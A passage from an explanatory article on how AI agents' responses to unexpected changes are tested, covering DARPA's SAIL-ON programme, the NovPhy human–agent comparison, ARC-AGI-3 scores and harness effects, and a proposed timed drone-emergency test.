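DARPA, which partly funded HYDRA and RAPid-Learn, tried this on a large scale in SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that ran from 2019 to 2023. DARPA selected ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them, with a firewall between the two groups. The evaluators used games, including Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft and Monopoly, and tasks such as recognising images or household activities. By the end, each agent had to handle changes in three of these domains and in a military one, so a method that worked in only one game was not enough.

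OTACON, the program that recognises activities in a home, shows the firewall's effects. Its developers prepared it for new kinds of activity, but the evaluation included none because the evaluators had no real data on them. The developers also had to tune it on changes they had made up themselves.

SAIL-ON sorted changes into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess.

| What changes | Chess example |
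|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes more time over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one of your own |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | To win, a player must capture one of each type of piece |
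| Events | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

In the last phase, the agents had to describe each change in these terms, so their designers knew the types in advance but not the particular changes.

Each trial began with a series of ordinary instances, such as games or days in a home. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduced a change that lasted until the end of the trial. A baseline agent that could not adapt went through the same trial for comparison.

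Holder and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the changes secret makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify the results. Publishing the changes would solve that problem, but future designers could then prepare for them.

### What the detection scores can miss

SAIL-ON measured detection with the same three scores used in OTACON's results: the share of correctly detected trials, the share of trials with a false alarm before the change (the false positive score), and the average delay in correctly detected trials, measured in instances.

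An agent can improve its first two scores by waiting. In the smart-home trials, the change always came between days 30 and 50. A program that ignored its data and reported a change on day 51 of every trial would have scored perfectly on both, with an average delay of about 11 days. OTACON took longer than that for six of the eight changes. A real agent would not know the range of dates, and Holder and colleagues also discouraged waiting by giving the agent correct answers to learn from only after it had reported a change. A more direct remedy would be to include some trials in which nothing changes.

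The delay score leaves out every change the agent missed. For example, one detector compared with OTACON monitors the error rate, and it had an average delay of zero days in detecting the arrival of visitors. That average came from only 2 of the 90 trials, because in the other 88 the detector raised a false alarm before the visitors arrived.

The false positive score depends on how long the ordinary period lasts. OTACON raised a false alarm in 11 per cent of the cold-weather trials, each of which had about 40 ordinary days. If false alarms come at a steady rate, that is about one every 340 days, and over a whole year the same program would raise at least one in about two-thirds of homes.

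### What the recovery scores can miss

Two further scores measure how well the agent performs its task after a change:

reaction performance = agent after the change / baseline before the change

task improvement = agent after the change / (agent after the change + baseline after the change)

Suppose the baseline completes 80 per cent of its tasks before a change and 30 per cent afterwards, while the agent completes 60 per cent afterwards. The agent's reaction performance is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so it does three-quarters as well as the baseline did before the change. Its task improvement is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67, where 0.5 would mean it did only as well as the baseline after the change.

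An agent that fails in all of the first 20 of 100 instances and then succeeds in 75 per cent of the rest gets the same scores as a steady agent, because it also averages 60 per cent. SAIL-ON therefore calculated both scores separately for the first 10 per cent of instances. In this example, the early reaction performance would be 0.75 for the steady agent and zero for the one that started badly. However, this early period lasted 20 days in the smart-home trials, and an instance could be a whole game in the game trials, so the early scores are of little use for judging how an agent responds in the first seconds.

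Reaction performance also ignores how good the agent was before the change. If it used to complete 95 per cent of its tasks and now completes 60 per cent, the score of 0.75 understates the loss. Some changes make a task easier. OTACON's reaction performance was 1.18 after a different person's data entered the home, which Holder and colleagues attribute to the extra activity it had to recognise.

Task improvement has the opposite weakness, because it ignores absolute performance. An agent that succeeds 2 per cent of the time when the baseline succeeds 1 per cent of the time also scores 0.67. If the baseline never succeeds, an agent that succeeds once gets a perfect score.

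### What the programme learned

Holder and colleagues report, without giving figures, that recovery in SAIL-ON did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents were resilient because their methods did not rely on whatever had changed.

When sensors appeared or stopped working, OTACON rarely detected the change, yet its reaction performance was about 1.04 in both cases. Holder and colleagues also tested a program that retrained every day on recent data, whether or not anything had changed. It adapted quickly without a detector, although it had the advantage of receiving correct answers from the first day. An agent that can update its knowledge easily and safely may therefore not need to detect changes, but daily retraining would not help a car that is about to drive into a flood.

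The programme also found that working out what kind of change had happened did not significantly help agents adapt. This is surprising because Singh and colleagues' language-model agents did much better when they diagnosed a fault before revising their strategy. The findings may differ because some diagnoses are more specific than others. Knowing that a change is of the type "interactions" gives an agent little idea of what to do, whereas knowing that it lacks permission to write to a directory suggests a remedy. If so, a test should reward diagnoses that are specific enough to act on, rather than correct labels.

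Evaluators also have no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a change will be. In one of the smart-home tests, the inhabitant pretended to leave home 6, 12 or 18 times a day. OTACON's accuracy fell furthest with 18 departures, as the evaluators intended, but it also recovered soonest, probably because it had more examples to learn from. An average score over many changes therefore depends heavily on which changes the evaluators chose.

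### NovPhy: 47 people and 11 agents

SAIL-ON compared its agents with a baseline program, which is a low standard if people would have coped easily. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) compared agents with people. Its test uses Science Birds, the copy of Angry Birds from the HYDRA tests, in which the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The researchers applied one change of each SAIL-ON type to five kinds of physical problem, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig, which made 40 combinations.

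The 47 participants were aged 20 to 35 and not experienced players. In each trial, they attempted one to four ordinary tasks and then four changed ones. After every task, they indicated whether they had noticed something new. They correctly detected 96 per cent of the changes, usually in the first changed task. Datalab, the best of the agents that had to detect changes themselves, averaged about 45 per cent and took about eight tasks to detect a change.

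The next table shows the percentage success rates of people and two learning agents after some practice with each change. The rates cover the last two of four changed tasks for people and the last 20 of 40 for the agents. Both agents use DQN, the reinforcement-learning method from the Atari tests, and one has an extra component for adapting to changes.

| Change | People | DQN with extra component | DQN that keeps learning |
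|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks in a new colour | 95 | 79 | 66 |
| A new fan blows objects sideways | 85 | 73 | 21 |
| An existing updraught gets stronger | 78 | 56 | 13 |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69 | 75 | 24 |
| The slingshot is on the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Gravity is upside down | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| The updraught pushes down instead of up | 78 | 45 | 9 |
| A storm starts after the first bird | 76 | 21 | 21 |

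People did better than the agents on every change except magnetism, where the agent needed more tasks to get ahead. The agents had ten times as many changed tasks as people, and the researchers told these two agents when the change happened. The agents' near-zero scores came from a built-in planner, which they used to aim and could not change. The planner assumed the usual slingshot position and normal gravity. The moved slingshot was among the easiest changes for people but impossible for the agents to handle, which supports the SAIL-ON finding that a change's difficulty depends on who faces it.

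The detection figures are less convincing than the success rates. Gamage and colleagues designed the tasks so that the old solution would stop working after the change. They acknowledge that this makes detection trivial in principle, because the agent only has to notice that it has started to fail. The participants knew that something new might appear because the researchers kept asking them about it. The participants also had at most four ordinary tasks in which they could raise a false alarm, while the agents had up to 40.

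People could also adapt without noticing a change. They were least likely to detect the stronger updraught when the task required only a slightly different angle, and in that case their success did not depend on detecting it. For some other changes, people who took longer to notice tended to do worse.

Most similar test beds cover fewer types of change. Gamage and colleagues note that GNOME, which alters the rules of Monopoly, covers the first three, while NovGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, covers two. NovelGym, which Shivam Goel and colleagues released in 2024, lets researchers add their own changes to a grid world and compare agents that plan, learn or do both. Because these test beds are public, anyone can repeat an experiment, but developers can also inspect the changes before testing their agents.

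NovPhy's agents predate the current generation of language models, so its results do not show how people compare with today's agents.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The more recent *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) also compares agents with people, using a collection of games that come without instructions. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, and has to work out what the actions do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

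To make remembered knowledge as useless as possible, the designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as pictures of keys, and avoided similarities to existing games. Players still need some basic assumptions, for example that objects persist and can collide. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are reserved for official evaluations and 55 for a competition.

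People who had never seen the games solved all of them. To compare an agent with people, the foundation counts actions:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the human baseline at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the agent scores 25 per cent for the level. Later levels count for more. An agent could score 63 per cent in total by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the rest, so the total is not the share of games it solved.

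Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. The best score at launch in March 2026 was 0.37 per cent, and a revision in April put the highest at 0.50 per cent, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

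The newest scores come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report published in December (Faisal, 2026). A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reportedly scored 100 per cent, but only with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Tufa Labs won the separate competition, scoring 72.56 per cent with a system that can run offline.

### How much do the ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the set-up?

A benchmark score can depend as much on the harness, the software that runs the model, as on the model itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official ARC-AGI-3 tests, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. It scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level,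 but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An agent that loses its reasoning after every action has to work out an unfamiliar world afresh each time, so the lower score partly reflected a lack of memory.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings available to every customer but not software built for these games. A high score achieved with such software may not carry over to unfamiliar games. In an early test, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game with a harness written by hand for that game, and zero on an unfamiliar one.

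Scores also depend on how a game presents information. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.37 per cent on the original benchmark, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. This suggests that much of the original gap came from visual and spatial reasoning rather than from discovering unknown rules. However, five games are a small sample, and the text versions were not exact copies because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

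Success may also make the test less novel. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training had already weakened its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. It improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The Decoder notes that none of this shows that Anthropic trained on the actual tasks. A model can learn a genre without seeing the particular games, much as SAIL-ON's designers knew the types of change but not the specific changes.

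### What ARC-AGI-3 leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can explore an unknown world, build a model of it and use that model to plan. These abilities matter for adaptation. Scores rose from below 1 to over 60 per cent in six months, which is strong evidence that language-model agents have improved at them. But the test's games lack several features of an emergency.

The agent knows from the first frame that it faces an unknown game, and nothing changes without warning, so it does not have to detect anything and cannot raise a false alarm.

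The games also have no deadline. They are turn-based, and the world stays still until the agent acts. The foundation chose this design to test reasoning rather than reflexes. Thinking does not count as an action, so an agent that spends ten minutes on each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a tenth of a second each.

Mistakes do little damage in these games. Some have an undo button, and an agent can restart a level at any time by using one action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). The foundation argues that counting actions accounts for risk, because an agent that acts less often is exposed to fewer hazards. But an agent that loses a level can try again and end up with only a modestly lower score, while a car that enters a flooded creek can't recover as easily.

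### What would a test of rapid response need?

No test described so far combines an unannounced change with a deadline measured in seconds and irreversible mistakes. A simulator could provide such a test, and *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022) gives examples it could include. While a drone explores the Amazon rainforest, a spider's web tangles a rotor, a large bird attacks from above, or an updraught pulls the drone off course. With some assumptions about the drone's sensors, these examples cover all three ways of falling outside the design scope.

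| Event | Why the drone is unprepared | What it could still notice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong updraught | It measures its own movement, but training never included such a strong push | Its speed is outside the usual range |
| Web on a rotor | It has no feature for webs | One motor needs more power than the others |
| Bird attacking from above | No sensor faces upwards | Nothing until the first blow |

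In the last case, the drone cannot avoid a bird it has no means of detecting, so testers should judge it by what it does after the first blow or after a warning from someone else.

A simulated test of response speed has to keep running while the agent thinks, and the agent should use the hardware it would carry in deployment. Average delay is a poor measure because a two-second response is excellent if a drone has ten seconds to act, but useless if it has one. Testers could run each event with 1, 3, 10 and 30 seconds before serious harm and report how often the agent responds adequately at each.

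Testers should score the agent's first encounter with an event, with no practice runs or restarts. This is easier with software than with people, because testers can restore a fresh copy of the agent before each event. They could present the same event again later and score it separately to find out whether the agent has learned anything. One good performance is weak evidence, so the test would need many different events. Even if an agent gets through 100 events without a failure, its true failure rate on events of that kind could still be almost 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

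SAIL-ON's recovery scores would rate a drone that lands safely about the same as one that crashes, because neither completes its mission. Suppose a completed mission is worth 1 point, a safe landing 0 and a crash −20. Out of 100 events, a bold drone completes 90 missions and crashes 10 times, while a cautious one completes 50 and lands safely 50 times. The bold drone has the better success rate, but its average score is −1.1, against 0.5 for the cautious one. Langley points out that damage can make some goals impossible, and asks whether an agent should then change what it values. A test should therefore give credit to an agent that abandons a mission because it has become impossible.

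**Ordinary periods.** Most of the flying time in a test should be uneventful, because an agent that lands at every gust of wind would do well if the test contained only emergencies. The ordinary periods should include some harmless oddities, such as an unfamiliar but distant animal, and the agent should lose points for each needless landing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent raises fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 ordinary hours without a false alarm. A hundred simulated copies could each fly 30 of those hours. Feeney and colleagues argue that the consequences of false alarms and missed events in actual use should determine an agent's alarm threshold, so the testers have to publish their point values in advance.

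The designers would also need data for tuning those thresholds. NovelCraft has separate sets of new objects for tuning and for the final test, with no object in both. A timed test could divide its events the same way and hide the final set from the agents' developers, as SAIL-ON did.

People should take the test too, with the same controls and time constraints, because no current evidence shows how well they would do. Unlike NovPhy's participants, they would have to believe they were in an ordinary flying exercise. People's memories can't be reset, so each person could meet only a few events before starting to expect them, and the comparison would need many volunteers. Once designers have studied the results, they can prepare for those events, so evaluators would have to invent new ones for every round.
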